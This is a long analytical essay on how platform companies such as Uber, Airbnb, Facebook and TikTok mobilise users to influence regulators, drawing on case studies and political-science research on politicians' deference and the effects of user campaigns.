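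In January 2016, TRAI official K.V. Sebastian wrote to Facebook that the company was reducing a consultation to "a crudely majoritarian and orchestrated opinion poll". Facebook replied that its users' support was "highly relevant", The Hindu reported. TRAI also objected that Facebook had appointed itself its users' spokesman without their consent. So many messages were some evidence that people liked the idea of free access, but they did not help TRAI with its questions about competition or other ways to get people online.

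Facebook also argued its case more conventionally, in written counter-comments on other people's submissions. It asked the regulator to judge such schemes case by case, as it said American and European regulators did, instead of banning them all. It argued that opponents had shown no actual harm, and that more than half of Free Basics users were paying for internet access within a month of signing up. That figure is less persuasive than it sounds, because it does not show how many of them were already paying.

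TRAI banned the whole practice on 8 February 2016. Its *Prohibition of Discriminatory Tariffs for Data Services Regulations, 2016* (2016) forbade networks to charge different prices for data depending on the content, with fines of up to 50,000 rupees a day. TRAI noted that most individual comments had not addressed its questions. It worried that networks would end up shaping the internet experience of the majority of Indians, who were not yet online. If people were offline because they could not afford data, TRAI did not see how free access to some content would enable them to pay for the rest.

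TRAI clearly did not decide by counting messages, and an elected politician might have found 1.89 million of them harder to ignore. But Free Basics is weaker evidence that insulation matters than it first appears. Facebook's opponents had mobilised too, and Knowledge at Wharton suggests that the advertising campaign turned opinion against the company, so a politician might have ruled the same way. More importantly, one of the main conditions for platform power was missing from the start, because few Indians depended on Free Basics. Many of those who wrote in were attached to Facebook, which they would keep whatever TRAI decided. People who had never been online stood to gain the most, but they could hardly have sent a message from a Facebook account.

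Amazon's sales tax dispute in New York is a useful comparison because shoppers there did use the service. After the state began to tax online sales, Amazon worked with the pro-business American Legislative Exchange Council and held off similar laws in other states for several years. But New York's highest court upheld the law, and in 2013 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The judges did not need to worry about shoppers, but they were also deciding a narrower question than the legislators, which was whether the state had the power to impose the tax.

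Culpepper and Thelen predict that courts and competition authorities will do the most to limit platform companies in the long run. But these bodies depend on politicians to write the laws and often to carry out their decisions. The US dispute over the video app TikTok shows how much this dependence can matter, and it produced some of the clearest public statements of fear about a platform's users.

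### Evidence of rules that nobody proposed

When a councillor quietly drops an idea, there is no vote to count, so researchers have to look for deference indirectly. They can interview politicians, read internal documents or study withdrawn bills, though each kind of evidence has its problems.

Interviews are the most direct evidence of why politicians hold back. In early 2023 President Joe Biden's administration was threatening to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold its stake. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, told Bloomberg that her instinct as a politician was that a ban would "literally lose every voter under 35, forever". She was exaggerating, but politicians rarely describe the fear so openly. *After Gen Z helped elect Biden, White House worries a TikTok ban* (Cooper, 2023) also reports that officials insisted politics was playing no part in their security review.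 Politicians have an obvious reason to deny that votes affect a national security decision, though on other subjects they might exaggerate the danger from voters to excuse doing nothing.

Cooper's interviews with students at Arizona State University suggest that the fear was exaggerated. The students thought a ban would be annoying, or was inevitable, but didn't expect it to change their view of Biden. One said she would be disappointed to lose the app but would still vote for him if there was no better Democrat. Another expected a different app to replace it. The views of a handful of students on one campus are not conclusive, although Biden had won Arizona by only about 10,000 votes.

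A year later the House of Representatives passed a bill to force the sale, by 352 votes to 65. Axios' *Democrats fear young voter backlash over TikTok bill* (2024) reports that several Democrats expected the bill to hurt them with young voters. Don Beyer of Virginia agreed that it could push people away, but voted for it. Dan Kildee of Michigan said the political risk had come up in conversations but "you just can't measure every vote on that scale". By then young users had flooded House offices with calls. One representative said that eight-year-olds had phoned him, and another was not especially worried because most callers sounded about twelve. TikTok had some 150 million American users, but many of the callers were too young to vote.

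The vote is a serious problem for any strong version of the theory. Legislators saw the danger of a backlash, and many believed in it, but they still passed the bill by a huge margin. The threat may nevertheless have led them to choose a less politically risky rule. The bill allowed TikTok to keep running under a new owner, and if the sale went smoothly, most users would notice very little. Wiley Nickel of North Carolina wanted voters to know that Democrats were not trying to get rid of the app. Legislators also had a more ordinary reason to prefer a sale, since their complaint was about the Chinese owner.

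Deference was perhaps easier to see after the law had passed. The Supreme Court, which is insulated from voters, upheld it in January 2025, but President Donald Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement until a sale to a group led by American investors closed a year later, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026). Trump had tried to ban the app himself in 2020. By the 2024 campaign he was promising to save it, and the deal let him say he had, as Sherman (2026) wrote for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. More than a third of American adults used the app, and Trump may have wanted their gratitude as much as he feared their anger. He may also simply have wanted the deal, and these motives are hard to separate.

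When a bill dies without a vote, the public record shows that it failed but may not show why. *NYC Council Introduction 948* (2024), on the website intro.nyc, lists the Airbnb bill's sponsor, contents, introduction date and final status, "Filed (End of Session)", but no reason for the outcome. The Hotel and Gaming Trades Council's *Airbnb-backed bills fail in City Council* credits the union's own coalition with the defeat, but the union has a motive to tell its members that. Council members might also have run out of time, or disliked the bill on its merits.

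This bill would have helped the platform, so if council members were deferring to anyone, it was to tenants and hotel workers. Politicians anticipate trouble from many groups. A researcher who collected only the dropped bills that would have hurt platforms would find many apparent cases of deference to platforms, but would miss the bills that politicians dropped because they feared other groups.

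Internal documents would be better evidence, because officials write them before they know how a dispute will end and usually without an audience in mind. A memo estimating how many riders lived in a marginal district, attached to a draft rule that was later dropped, would come close to proof. Culpepper and Thelen provide no such documents.

Comparing cities could provide some of the missing evidence. Suppose twenty cities had similar traffic problems and similar councils, but Uber had many more riders in some than in others. If councillors proposed fewer limits on Uber where it had more riders, and its lobbying did not explain the difference, that would be some evidence of deference. The researcher would still need to rule out that those councillors simply thought the service was good for the city.

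### What congressional staff believe about voters

Deference depends on what politicians think voters want, and members of the US Congress get much of that information through their staff. Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018), in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, tested how accurate it is. In August 2016 they asked senior aides what percentage of people in their own district or state supported each of five policies, including background checks on gun sales and a higher minimum wage. They compared the aides' guesses with estimates from large opinion surveys.

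Support for background checks ran from 73% to 95% across the districts and states, yet 91% of the aides underestimated it, and 78% underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide emissions. The aides also tended to assume that voters agreed with them. Every Democratic aide underestimated support for repealing the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law, and nearly every Republican aide overestimated it.

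Aides with more experience or closer elections were generally no more accurate in estimating public opinion. On background checks for gun buyers, Republican aides in competitive seats did better than those in safe ones, but even aides who expected to win by two points were off by about 43 percentage points. Politicians in close races should be the most afraid of angering a company's users. If these findings carry over to platform power, those politicians are little better than their colleagues at judging whether a backlash is coming.

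Aides who relied more on business and conservative groups, relative to unions and other mass-membership groups, also made larger errors. The business groups in the survey mostly took conservative positions, so Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues could not separate the effect of business from that of ideology. But the pattern suggests one way lobbying could create what looks like platform power. A company might persuade an aide that a rule would make voters furious, and the politician would then hold back even though few voters would be angry.

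An experiment in the same survey supports this possibility. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues asked the aides to imagine receiving letters about a bill and varied who had written them. When the writers were employees of a large local company, 62% of aides thought the letters were at least somewhat representative of opinion in the constituency. Only 34% thought so when the writers were described simply as constituents, and 29% when they belonged to a nonprofit citizens' group. The survey did not include letters from a company's customers, so aides might give platform users some of the credibility of employees or treat them like anyone else who writes in. In follow-up interviews, some aides said they could tell whether a message came from inside the district, which would be a disadvantage for a company whose users live elsewhere.

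Only 101 aides took part in the survey, a response rate of 9.6%, and each version of the letters went to between 17 and 36 of them. None of the five policies concerned a technology company, so the survey cannot show whether aides would overestimate or underestimate anger over a new rule for Amazon. Researchers could test this by asking aides to predict how many constituents would change their vote over a particular rule, and then asking the constituents.

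## How firms turn users into lobbyists

In 2012 the city council in Washington, D.C., considered rules that Uber opposed. Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, first looked for allies in the local technology industry. When the online-deals company LivingSocial did not respond, he wrote to thousands of Uber's Washington customers, saying that the council would make it impossible to lower fares and keep the service reliable. *Uber's first experiment in mobilising their users* (Carrigan, 2017) takes this account from Brad Stone's book *The Upstarts*. Kalanick sent the appeal on a Monday night. HuffPost reported that council members were complaining about their inboxes at breakfast on Tuesday, and that Mary Cheh, who had proposed the amendment Uber opposed, withdrew it.

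Uber then did this across the United States. By late 2014 it said more than 450,000 riders had signed its petitions, sometimes at seven signatures a second, according to a *Washington Post* story quoted in PYMNTS's *Uber Practicing A New Form Of Lobbying Pressure*.

### A campaign in New York, step by step

In 2015 New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, and the city council planned to limit the growth of ride-hailing companies to 1% a year. Uber hired the political consultant Bradley Tusk, whose firm had only weeks to mobilise thousands of riders and drivers (*Tusk Strategies' Campaign for Uber in New York City*, Kellogg School of Management, 2016).

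A company first selects users by location. Uber aimed its appeal at people who opened its app in New York. When Virginia tried to shut it down, Uber wrote to all its customers in the state, and in Illinois it sent riders an interactive map for finding their state representative. The company wants to reach local voters, but a phone's location does not show where its owner votes, so a tourist in Manhattan could presumably have responded too.

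Next, the company presents the rule as a loss. Uber added an option to its app called "de Blasio's Uber", which showed riders long waits or no cars at all. If the bill passed, Uber told them, "This is what Uber will look like in NYC" (The Washington Times, 2015). The bill would have limited Uber's growth without removing any cars from the road. Uber argued that demand would outgrow its fleet, because it could add only 201 cars in the following year, fewer than were joining in a week. Quartz wrote that it was hard to say whether the limit would cause such long waits, but expected the service to suffer. Riders saw Uber's forecast where they normally saw real cars, and the message didn't mention the traffic congestion that the council wanted to reduce.

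The company also makes it easy for users to complain. New Yorkers who tapped the option could email the mayor and the council a form letter that Uber had written, and users in Illinois could send a testimonial with one click.

Finally, the company presents the messages as the voice of the public. The mayor and council received 17,000 emails against the limit, according to the sociologist Edward Walker, and Uber offered free rides to a rally at City Hall. It also bought television advertisements and sent mailers attacking politicians who supported the bill. The Associated Press article *Uber takes on de Blasio* reported that a spokesman for the mayor called the app feature part of an "ugly" campaign. On 22 July the city shelved the limit and announced a four-month traffic study instead (Kokalitcheva, 2015, *Uber wins round 1 in fight with NYC mayor*). New York did impose a cap in August 2018,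 so Uber gained three years.

Nobody can say how much of that delay came from the emails and how much from the advertising. But Uber did use the campaign to tell riders whom to blame, and that autumn it ran another in its app against Ann Kitchen, a council member in Austin, Texas.

Such campaigns may also make politicians more cautious next time. Dissent's *When Uber Came to Town* found that most local policymakers in Washington were "nervous about crossing these companies". One recalled that Uber "had just been kicking our ass in the court of public opinion". In October 2014 the city's council approved rules for app-based services by 12 votes to 1, despite a mass protest by cab drivers.

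### Why riders rarely write on their own

Without a company's help, few riders would write to a councillor about taxi rules. Political scientists call this a collective action problem. A rule harms each rider only a little, and one more email is unlikely to change the result, so each has a reason to leave the writing to somebody else. Taxi owners are fewer and have much more to lose, so they organise more easily.

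In simple terms, a rider will send a message if:

*(chance that it changes the result × what the rule would cost her) + satisfaction of having her say > cost of her time*

Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule would cost a ride-hailing user $50 a year and her message to a legislator has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stopping it. The expected benefit to her of sending the message is half a cent. If she values her time at $20 an hour, spending half an hour on a letter costs her $10, while ten seconds of tapping in the app costs about six cents. Neither is worthwhile for the money alone. She would have to be angry to write the letter, but the mild irritation of seeing a map with no cars on it is enough to make her tap a button.

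The ease of sending form emails also makes them hard to interpret. A councillor can tell that someone who spent part of an evening writing a letter by hand cares about the issue, but can infer very little about how someone will vote in November from a form email that took ten seconds to send.

The company also decides which political messages users can easily send. Collier, Dubal and Carter (2018), in *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, describe Uber as a surrogate for customers and drivers, who are too scattered to have much power of their own. This helps them only when Uber's interests match theirs. Uber gave riders a button for opposing regulation, but those who wanted stricter checks on drivers had to find the councillor's address themselves.

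In a later dispute in California, the state's utilities regulator called for fingerprint checks on drivers in Uber's service for teenagers, and Uber protested to both the regulator and its users. The economist Ben Edelman objects in *Teen Safety, Uber’s Protests, and the Democratic Process* that Uber never properly explained why the checks would be so difficult. Many parents might have welcomed the checks, but they were hearing about them from the company that would have to pay for them.

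In 2017, Uber's terms and conditions allowed it to use customers' information to "inform you about elections, ballots, referenda and other political and policy processes" related to its services, as Culpepper and Thelen point out. Most riders probably didn't expect this when they gave Uber their phone number.

### Airbnb's host clubs

Airbnb asked far fewer people for help than Uber did, but it asked much more of each. For *The Airbnb 'Movement' for Deregulation* (2021), the sociologist Luke Yates interviewed 21 former members of Airbnb's public policy staff, who had worked in 14 countries across North America and Europe. Fifteen had been "community organisers", whose job was to recruit hosts and prepare them to campaign.

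Airbnb developed the method during early fights over regulation in San Francisco, Barcelona and New York. In San Francisco it spent more than $8.5 million opposing Proposition F, a 2015 ballot measure that would have tightened the rules on short-term rentals, according to *Community or Corporate Control?* (Zhang, Liu and Kang, 2025). It then set out to start "Home Sharing Clubs" in 100 cities.

Airbnb later claimed over 400 clubs worldwide but only 3,000 members, an average of seven or eight per club. Many clubs looked defunct, and some had only one or two members. The clubs were concentrated where Airbnb was in political trouble, with six each in Barcelona and San Francisco, while most cities on the list had one.

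Organisers typically began by phoning every host in a city, using Airbnb's own records. They wanted people who let a single property, relied on the income and had a good story, such as a lost job, an illness or a bereavement. They did not want landlords with several properties. "My mission was actually to keep them away," said one organiser in southern Europe. Another said that nobody wants to hear a property manager plead for his business.

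The organisers then followed what some of them called the "three date model". The first meeting might be a friendly lunch at Airbnb's office. The second was in the host's home or a nearby café, where the questions became more personal. One organiser would ask about the host's relationship with their parents and the hardest thing they had been through. The requests grew too, from signing a petition to writing to a politician and, for the best storytellers, testifying at a public hearing.

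Airbnb paid for much of the hosts' campaigning, including rooms, breakfast at Saturday training sessions and chartered buses to state capitals. Staff edited hosts' stories and helped them rehearse, sometimes with colleagues flown in from other cities. Staff also made placards, after hardly anyone came to a sign-making party. When one organiser wore her Airbnb T-shirt to a protest, a colleague told her to change so that nobody would know the company was there.

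Airbnb nevertheless described the clubs as "independent, host-led local organizations". Some hosts did act independently, which caused the organisers a lot of trouble. People who let out a spare room often wanted tougher rules for landlords with many flats, and said so. One organiser tried to steer them by suggesting which parts of their story to emphasise. Another cut off a club that had "flipped". A third, new to the job, invited 200 hosts to an event meant for 15 and found that about 30% of their anger was directed at Airbnb.

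Airbnb had to search for those 200 hosts who agreed with it and then manage them carefully, which shows that a platform's users are not automatically its allies. The hosts it selected also gave officials an unrepresentative picture of its business. According to one study that Yates cites, 59% of Airbnb's listings were professional accommodation and only 8% were a single room in someone's home.

The former staff disagreed about whether any of this was a problem. About a quarter had clear misgivings. Kate, who had worked on the American West Coast, called it "weaponizing people's emotions" for financial gain, and thought it undemocratic to set trained campaigners against unpaid local activists. Iñigo, who also worked there, thought hosts benefited from learning how local government works, since Airbnb could not stop them using that skill against it. Brianna admitted to "a little bit of astroturfing"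 (faking a grassroots movement), but doubted that political organising was ever pure. Some hosts in central Europe told an organiser that Airbnb's staff should be talking to the politicians themselves.

Most of the interviewees thought the clubs worked, crediting them with softer rules or with delays that let Airbnb keep growing, but they found the effect hard to measure. Their job had been to win, so their confidence isn't strong evidence.

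### Four forms of mobilisation

In *The Practices of Platform Power*, a chapter of his book *Platform Politics*, Yates (2025) groups these techniques into four forms. He uses "platform power" to mean mobilising users and allies, whereas Culpepper and Thelen mean an influence that companies can have without mobilising anyone. Yates's sense is closer to corporate grassroots lobbying, which is campaigning by citizens, users or allies whom a company recruits, funds or coordinates. The table takes its names for the four forms from the University of Manchester's *How platform businesses mobilize their users and allies* (2023), a summary of his earlier article.

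| Form | What the company does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary mobilisation | Asks users to sign or write during a particular dispute | The scooter company Bird used its app to have riders email lawmakers in Santa Monica |
| Grassroots alliance | Supports an existing civic group, which campaigns on its side | Uber and Mothers Against Drunk Driving |
| Front group | Creates or funds a group that appears independent | Airbnb's host clubs |
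| Curated storytelling | Selects and coaches users whose lives make a sympathetic case | Hosts who testified at public hearings |

A company can combine them, as Airbnb did by building clubs and then choosing storytellers from among the members.

The alliance with Mothers Against Drunk Driving is the hardest to judge. Uber donated to the group and offered it promotions, and the group organised letters to California's governor against a bill that would have required Uber to carry commercial insurance. Insurance has little to do with drunk driving, so the money may well have influenced the group. But the group might have helped without being paid, because Uber gives drunk people an alternative to driving.

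Yates disputes Culpepper and Thelen's view that this is a new kind of power. American consultancies have sold grassroots campaigns to companies since the 1980s, and tobacco, drug and fossil fuel companies have used them. In his account, platform companies improved on this practice. They tend to hire organisers directly, often from charities and election campaigns, and they already have their users' contact details and a great deal of information about them.

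The methods have since spread back to other industries. In 2019 the vaping company Juul hired many organisers, a number of them from Airbnb, to build a network of supportive customers. Juul sells a product and is not a platform, so a company can evidently run a user campaign without platform power. Thousands of emails to city hall are therefore not enough to show that the senders depend on the service.

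Yates is right about the techniques, but he only partly answers Culpepper and Thelen. They mainly want to explain why politicians hold back before a campaign begins, and the history of consultancies does little to explain that. Yates also thinks the campaigns have only partly succeeded in building movements to rival the companies' critics.

### Amazon's referendum

Amazon tried appealing to voters before Uber had a button in its app for doing so. The Supreme Court's 1992 ruling in *Quill v. North Dakota* had let Amazon sell across much of the country without collecting sales tax. California, short of money after the financial crash of 2008 and 2009, passed a law to tax more online sales. In 2011 Amazon and another online retailer, Overstock.com, campaigned for a referendum to overturn it.

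Walmart, Target, Home Depot and Best Buy, which already had to collect the tax, campaigned against Amazon. Their lobby group, the Alliance for Main Street Fairness, complained that Amazon was prepared to spend tens of millions of dollars to avoid collecting it.

Californians never voted on Amazon's ballot measure, because the company called off its campaign after reaching a deal with legislators that delayed collection of the tax for a year. Amazon's ability to bargain with the prospect of a popular vote suggests that legislators thought it might win, or at least did not want to wait a year to find out. But Amazon still had to accept the tax, even though it was offering voters lower prices. A decade later, ride-hailing and delivery companies took their own California ballot measure, Proposition 22, to a vote.

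Amazon's work with the American Legislative Exchange Council against similar taxes elsewhere also involved the public. The group's agenda in 2010 included a discussion of "how to mobilize grass roots opposition to new state sales taxes". Shoppers do dislike sales tax, but their opposition may not have been entirely spontaneous.

### The 2012 blackout and TikTok's phone calls

Two appeals to the US Congress, twelve years apart, had opposite results. In January 2012 the House was considering the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) and the Senate was considering the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA). The bills would have let the government and copyright owners seek court orders to cut foreign piracy sites off from American search engines, advertisers and payment companies. Film and music companies supported them, while internet companies and civil liberties groups warned of censorship.

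On 18 January the English-language Wikipedia replaced its articles for a day with a black page and a tool for finding one's representatives. Google put a black bar over its logo and linked to a petition, which it said seven million people signed. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, said more than eight million people used its tool. Several of PIPA's sponsors, including Marco Rubio of Florida, withdrew their support that day. Two days later Senate majority leader Harry Reid postponed the vote, and neither bill became law.

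TikTok made its own appeal on 7 March 2024, when a House committee was about to vote on the bill to force its sale. A full-screen notice warned users of a "total ban" and let them enter their postcode and tap a button to call their representative. Congressional phones rang all day, and the committee approved the bill by 50 votes to 0. The full House passed it six days later, and President Biden signed it into law in April.

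Users' dependence on a service does not seem to decide such contests. TikTok did worse than the 2012 campaign, even though its users stood to lose an app that many of them opened every day. In 2012 hardly anyone expected to lose Google or Wikipedia, and the threat to the internet was fairly abstract.

TikTok was mostly asking people to save TikTok, whereas the 2012 protest included Wikipedia, which is run by a charity, along with several large companies, thousands of smaller sites and civil liberties groups. Legislators could treat that protest as a movement about free speech because Wikipedia had no profits to protect.

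Opinion in Washington was also more divided in 2012. The entertainment and technology industries were on opposite sides, and the White House had criticised parts of the bills a few days before the blackout, so a senator who changed sides had prominent allies. In 2024 the two parties largely agreed that Chinese ownership was a security risk.

That agreement probably made TikTok's appeal counterproductive. Legislators feared that a Chinese-owned company could use the app to influence Americans, and they had just watched it fill their phone lines in a morning. The appeal also suffered because some callers were children and because the company's warning of a total ban didn't mention the option of a sale. The calls were good evidence that people liked TikTok, but they didn't address legislators' concern about its owner.

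The two cases differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered most. Legislators in 2012 had also never seen a protest quite like the blackout, but by 2024 they had years of experience with companies asking users to write in.

### Real users and undisclosed organisers

Critics regard much of this as corporate lobbying in disguise. The consumer group Public Citizen studied Uber's conflicts with eight American cities and argued that the company posed as a scrappy outsider while having far more political power than its opponents. According to Yates in The Conversation, the British charity Community Organisers worries that officials will respond to a company's campaign as they would to a real grassroots one. Some former Airbnb staff thought this was already happening.

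Defenders reply that the users and their interests are real. The libertarian magazine Reason (2013) described the Washington dispute as a victory for Uber and its customers over the taxi lobby and its allies on the council. The magazine has a point, because taxi owners had been lobbying for years without anyone calling it an attack on democracy. Some Washington residents also had serious complaints about taxis, including racist treatment of Black passengers, and Uber gave them an alternative and an easy way to defend it. Even Yates, who is highly critical of Airbnb, accepts that its hosts were genuine and that nobody paid them to protest.

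Both sides can be right, because a real person can take part in a misleading campaign. Uber's New York riders knew who was asking them to write, and a councillor who receives thousands of identical emails can guess. Airbnb's method was more deceptive. An official who heard a retired teacher explain that she needed the income from her spare room could not have known that Airbnb had picked her from a list, rehearsed her testimony and left out the host who owned fifteen flats. Even if her story was true, it could mislead the official about who would benefit.

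Airbnb told The Conversation that it had announced the clubs at a press conference in 2015, that they had always worked closely with its teams, and that it was "incredibly proud" of the work. The public announcement is a fair reply to the charge of total secrecy, but the clubs' close work with Airbnb's teams is harder to reconcile with the company's description of them as independent.

Disclosure rules cover little of this. The main US federal lobbying law applies to contacts with officials and does not require a company to report what it spends asking the public to contact them. Yates found in 2021 that Washington State regulates grassroots lobbying, and that California and Canada do so to a lesser extent. Britain's register exempted in-house lobbyists, which left up to 80% of corporate lobbying outside it. Since platform companies tend to employ their own organisers, most of the work Yates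 describes would have gone unrecorded there. Spending on ballot measures is easier to trace, because campaign finance laws usually require committees to report it.

Yates wants lobbying registers to include grassroots campaigns above a certain cost, and to list who pays for them, whom they target and what methods they use. The threshold would spare small citizens' groups the paperwork but still cover Airbnb's buses, training sessions and hundreds of organisers. An in-app message to a million riders costs a company almost nothing to send, so the threshold might exclude it unless the rules also counted recipients.

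## What user campaigns won and cost ride-hailing firms

The lack of disclosure also makes it hard for researchers to tell whether such campaigns work. Uber's campaigns are easier to trace than most because it gathered signatures on public petition sites. *By the People and for the People* (Wen, Walker and Yue, 2025) used those petitions to compare American states from 2012 to 2019. States where Uber rallied its riders legalised ride-hailing faster but also regulated it more strictly.

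### Counting campaigns, lobbyists and laws

The comparison covers 50 states over eight years, or 400 state-years. It begins in 2012, when Uber launched UberX, its cheap service in which people drive their own cars, and ends when nearly every state had a ride-hailing law.

The first outcome is legalisation, which Wen and colleagues dated from the first state law that allowed ride-hailing. Such a law mattered to Uber because it could override city bans. Between 2009 and 2019, 64 cities issued 130 bans.

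The other outcome, strictness, counts how many of four user-protection rules a state had. The rules were insurance above the level the companies had agreed with car insurers in March 2015, fingerprint checks on drivers, an extra commercial licence, and a yearly vehicle inspection by a third party. Taxi companies wanted their new rivals to face all four. Uber opposed them because they raised costs or discouraged part-time drivers. By 2019, 14 states required the inspections, ten the licence, ten the higher insurance and five the fingerprint checks, but no state had all four rules. A state had a score only once ride-hailing was legal there, so this part of the analysis uses 220 state-years.

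Both measures are a little rough. Calder, Maidt and colleagues (2019) also count 49 states with ride-hailing laws in *Regulation of Transportation Network Companies*, a guide for Washington State's legislature, but four of those laws deal mainly with insurance, including Washington's, which left most other rules to the cities. The fingerprinting count is hard to check. Moran (2017) reported in *From the Mailbag* that no state required fingerprints in March 2017, so either five states added the rule within about two years or Wen and colleagues defined it more broadly.

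The study recorded a campaign only as present or absent in each state-year. About a tenth of state-years had one, and Uber was behind all of them. The study left out petitions aimed at cities, so the New York fight over "de Blasio's Uber" does not count.

For comparison, Wen and colleagues measured lobbying by the share of a state's registered lobbyists who worked for ride-hailing companies. They counted people rather than dollars because 33 states do not require lobbyists to report spending. The average share was 0.72%, which is not small given how many industries lobby a state government. *Uber State Interference* (Borkholder, Montgomery and colleagues, 2018) found that Uber had 370 lobbyists in 44 states in 2016. Uber and Lyft together had more lobbyists than Amazon, Microsoft and Walmart combined. Borkholder and colleagues wrote for two workers' rights groups, but their count comes from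 the same public database that Wen and colleagues used.

### Faster laws and stricter rules

In the models that Wen and colleagues used, a coefficient gives the change in the logarithm of an outcome. To turn it into a ratio, one raises the number *e*, about 2.718, to the power of the coefficient. The coefficient for campaigns and legalisation was 1.555, so:

*rate of legalisation with a campaign ÷ rate without one = e^1.555 ≈ 4.7*

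States with campaigns had over 75% more of the four rules than states without them, after adjusting for taxi protests, local bans, party control, income and several other differences. The coefficient for strictness was 0.563, and e^0.563 is about 1.76.

For lobbying, Wen and colleagues reported the effect of a one-standard-deviation change in the lobbying share. The standard deviation, a measure of how much the share typically varied, was 0.76 percentage points, so the coefficient has to be multiplied by 0.76 before it is used as an exponent.

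| | Rate of legalisation | Strictness of rules |
|---|---|---|
| A user campaign | e^1.555 ≈ 4.7 times as high | e^0.563 ≈ 1.76 times as high |
| One standard deviation more lobbying | e^(0.489 × 0.76) ≈ 1.45 times as high | e^(−0.294 × 0.76) ≈ 0.80 times as high |

Lobbying was associated with almost 50% faster legalisation and rules about 20% less strict, both of which Uber wanted. User campaigns were associated with a much larger increase in the speed of legalisation, but also with stricter rules.

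The two rows are not directly comparable because a campaign either happens or does not, while lobbying varies in amount. One campaign is associated with the same rise in legalisation as hiring about 3.2 percentage points more of a state's lobbyists. The highest share in any state-year was 3.28%.

If a state without a campaign had a 10% chance of legalising in a given year, a rate 4.7 times as high would give a state with a campaign a chance of about 39%, not 47%. The estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error that implies a plausible range of about 2.7 to 8.3 times. Wen and colleagues report all 400 state-years for this model, although an analysis of this kind would normally drop a state once it had legalised. The result is better read as a strong association than as an exact multiple.

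The campaigns could also change only when states legalised ride-hailing, since almost every state eventually did. Colorado passed the first state law in 2014, and 48 states had one by June 2017, according to the Texas A&M Transportation Institute's *Transportation Network Company (TNC) Legislation*. Legalisation a year or two earlier was still very valuable to a company trying to sign up drivers and riders before its rivals.

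The 75% increase in strictness is smaller than it sounds, because states that had legalised ride-hailing had an average of only 0.83 of the four rules. In a simpler model, Wen and colleagues found that a campaign was associated with about half a rule more. The association also held for each rule separately, although for fingerprinting it was not statistically significant at the usual level.

In Texas, lobbying won terms that a public campaign could not. Austin required fingerprint checks, and in 2016 Uber and Lyft spent $8.6 million on a ballot campaign to replace the city's rules. They lost, having spent about $200 for every vote they won, and left the city two days later. For the state's 2017 legislative session, Uber had 26 lobbyists and spent between $820,000 and $1.6 million. That May, the legislature overrode the ride-hailing rules of Austin and every other Texas city. Legislators may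 have been responding partly to the companies' departure, which had left Austin's riders without either service.

But Uber's users sometimes helped it get the rules it wanted. In January 2016, the Miami-Dade County commission in Florida was considering two proposals, one of which would have treated taxis and ride-hailing more equally. Uber emailed every rider in the area with the subject line "Save Uber in Miami-Dade". According to Borkholder and colleagues, the commission's chair, who received a copy of every message sent to his colleagues, withdrew the stricter proposal. Wen and colleagues excluded local campaigns like this one, so their results may not apply to city and county governments.

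### Why support for Uber could bring stricter rules

Riders and Uber both wanted the service to be legal, but riders had less reason to want lenient safety rules. In a 2016 survey that Wen and colleagues cite, 76% of ride-hailing users considered insurance, driver registration and vehicle identification essential to public safety. A legislator could please such riders by both legalising and regulating Uber.

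Wen and colleagues tested four explanations for how campaigns might have led to this result. One was that campaigns made politicians pay more attention to what the public wanted, in which case they should have mattered most where politicians had most to fear from voters. The researchers measured this by how evenly the two parties divided the seats in the legislature, and their results supported the explanation. Their estimates imply that a campaign was associated with about three times the rate of legalisation and rules 14% stricter in a legislature split 75 to 25, compared with about seven and a half times the rate and rules more than twice as strict in one split 55 to 45. They found no such pattern for lobbying.

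This is some of the better evidence that fear of voters matters, because it comes from how legislatures acted and not only from what politicians told reporters. But a closely divided legislature can still consist mostly of members with safe seats, so the measure reflects parties' fear of voters better than individual legislators' fear.

Wen and colleagues also found evidence that media salience, meaning how prominent an issue is in the news, weakened the link between campaigns and legalisation. They counted the previous year's news reports in each state about sexual harassment, assaults and crashes involving Uber or Lyft. Where there were no such reports, the rate of legalisation was about 6.5 times as high with a campaign as without one. Each additional report reduced that advantage by about 5%, and it disappeared at around 34 reports. More reports were also associated with stricter rules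 after a campaign. Wen and colleagues had proposed that campaigns *cause* coverage of safety problems, but reports from the year before cannot show that.

Wen and colleagues found no support for the idea that Uber compromised by accepting strict rules in exchange for becoming legal. Under such a bargain, the strict rules should have come mainly in the law that legalised the service. When the researchers counted only rules passed afterwards, campaigns were still associated with stricter rules. This makes an explicit trade less likely, but it does not rule out an understanding that safety rules would follow later.

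The last explanation was that users departed from the company's message, which Wen and colleagues call "going rogue". Riders could edit Uber's prewritten message in 54% of the campaigns. Campaigns were associated with faster legalisation whether or not riders could edit the message. But editable messages were also associated with rules about twice as strict, while the association for fixed messages was small and statistically insignificant. For example, a rider who wrote that she loved Uber but had once had a frightening driver would have given her legislator reason both to legalise the service and to check its drivers.

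Nobody knows whether riders wrote anything like that, because Wen and colleagues could not get the messages. They call this evidence "suggestive", which seems right because the margins of error around the two estimates overlap, and Uber may have allowed editing in states that differed in other ways. An archive of the emails to one legislature would be better evidence than another statistical model.

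The number of signatures seemed to make no difference. States with more signatures did not legalise faster or regulate more strictly, and the existence of a campaign predicted both outcomes even after accounting for signatures. This doesn't fit well with the idea that legislators were counting votes, because 30,000 angry riders should worry them more than 3,000. Perhaps they treated any campaign as a warning, regardless of its size. But the petition sites had closed by the time of the research, so Wen and colleagues had to estimate the numbers from archived pages and news stories that often gave only a round figure, and the resulting errors could be large enough to hide a real effect.

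### Uber's choice of battlegrounds

The main difficulty in interpreting the results is that Uber did not choose at random which states to campaign in. If it campaigned where it faced the strongest opposition, those states might have ended up with stricter rules anyway, and the campaigns would wrongly appear to have caused them.

The same habit would make campaigns look less useful for legalisation, since hostile states should have been slower to legalise. The legalisation result is therefore somewhat more convincing than the one on strictness. But Uber might also have timed its petitions for years when a bill was already close to passing, in which case the campaigns would get credit for laws that would have passed anyway.

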